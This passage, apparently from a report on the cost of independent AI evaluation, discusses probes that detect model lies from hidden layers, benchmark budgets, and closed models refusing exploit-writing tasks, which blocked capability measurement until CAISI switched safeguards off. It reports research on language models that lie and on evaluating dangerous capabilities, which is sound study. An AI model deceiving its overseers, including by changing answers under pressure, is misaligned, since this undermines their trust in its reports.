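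The exchange rate between data and access differs from model to model. Probes that read only the reply scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so access could improve the score much more on Mistral's. Mistral's was also the only model for which more data could make up for the missing layers. Measuring the exchange rate requires full access to the model, so outsiders can't work it out for a closed model before asking for access.

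Extra transcripts also made the probes worse at recognising unfamiliar kinds of lies, lowering the average score by 0.015 to 0.028 at every level of hidden-layer access. On one kind of lie, in which a model changes its answer under pressure, the probes for two models fell to about chance. Probes trained on thousands of instructed lies may have learned to recognise the effects of the instruction.

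The experiments are far from an examination of a frontier model, because two tasks used tiny classifiers and the third used open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. The curves show the best of the 64 runs, chosen by its score on the test data, so an examiner who trained one probe should expect worse results. The study measures compute by probe size, not GPU spending, and therefore can't show whether a larger token budget could replace access.

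### Do rising costs shut out independent examiners?

Hugging Face argues that academics, journalists and even AI safety institutes now run out of money before they reach a technical limit. If only developers can afford reliable results, they will end up judging their own models. The opposing view is that falling token prices and selective testing will keep examination affordable.

A university group could afford the computing for any of the examinations in the under-$10,000 band. Other campaigns of similar size cost about as much. *AgenticVBench* (2026) tested several models and harnesses on 100 video-editing and post-production tasks, three times each, for about $7,477. *SecProbe* (2026) budgets about $5,000 to test nine models once on 353 security tasks with two harnesses, which works out to $0.79 per run. Creating each task costs about $0.64. Earlier large campaigns were also expensive.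 According to Hugging Face, HELM cost about $100,000 for 30 models in 2022, and an independent reproduction of HAL cost $46,000.

Cost can still make the results less reliable. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) ran each model only once on its computer-use tasks, following an earlier benchmark. The paper says the earlier benchmark probably used single runs partly because each cost up to thousands of dollars, and partly because results should vary little across more than 300 tasks. A single run may be enough for an average score, but not for measuring reliability. Hugging Face's argument is strongest for studies like the six-model PaperBench comparison, since few university groups could raise about $171,000 for a single paper.

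Cost is a much weaker constraint for national institutes. If the price of testing the newest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 in a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found for ordinary benchmarks, this report calculates that the lean programme would cost $4.6 million to $6.6 million and the thorough programme $32 million to $95 million. The lean programme would still fit within CAISI's appropriation, but the thorough programme would exceed AISI's whole budget at the top of its range.

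Falling prices help most when an examiner can choose which model to use. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran several models on the same research and engineering tasks in June and July. Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.790, and cost $89.90 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50 per task, and the cheapest model cost $3.90 but scored lower. An examiner can use a cheaper model to create tasks or read transcripts, but can't substitute it for the model under examination.

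Selective testing can save a lot of tokens. SecProbe chooses later tasks based on earlier results, so it needs fewer attempts to estimate a model's ability. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) sets its limits in dollars and uses the same runs to calculate the success rate at every smaller budget, so an examiner can see where extra spending stopped helping. But saving tokens has a limited effect on the total cost of a programme whose largest expense is staff. If the thorough programme cut the tokens for its eight sweeps by 57%, the smallest saving in AISI's trials of early stopping, its total cost would fall by 9% (arithmetic).

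Lower prices and selective testing don't help when a model refuses the task. *CyberDualEval* (2026) gave each of ten models security tasks in 1,290 phases, with up to 5 million tokens per phase. At $1 per million tokens, testing one model would cost at most $6,450 (our calculation). Five of the seven closed models refused every request to write an exploit or a proof of concept (code that demonstrates a flaw), so those tests couldn't show how well they write exploits.

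Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the lower-risk requests for a proof of concept and 75.8% of the higher-risk ones. CAISI tested the same model on a different set of exploit tasks with the system-level safeguards switched off, which allowed it to measure what the model could do. The model achieved 38% of the possible milestones.
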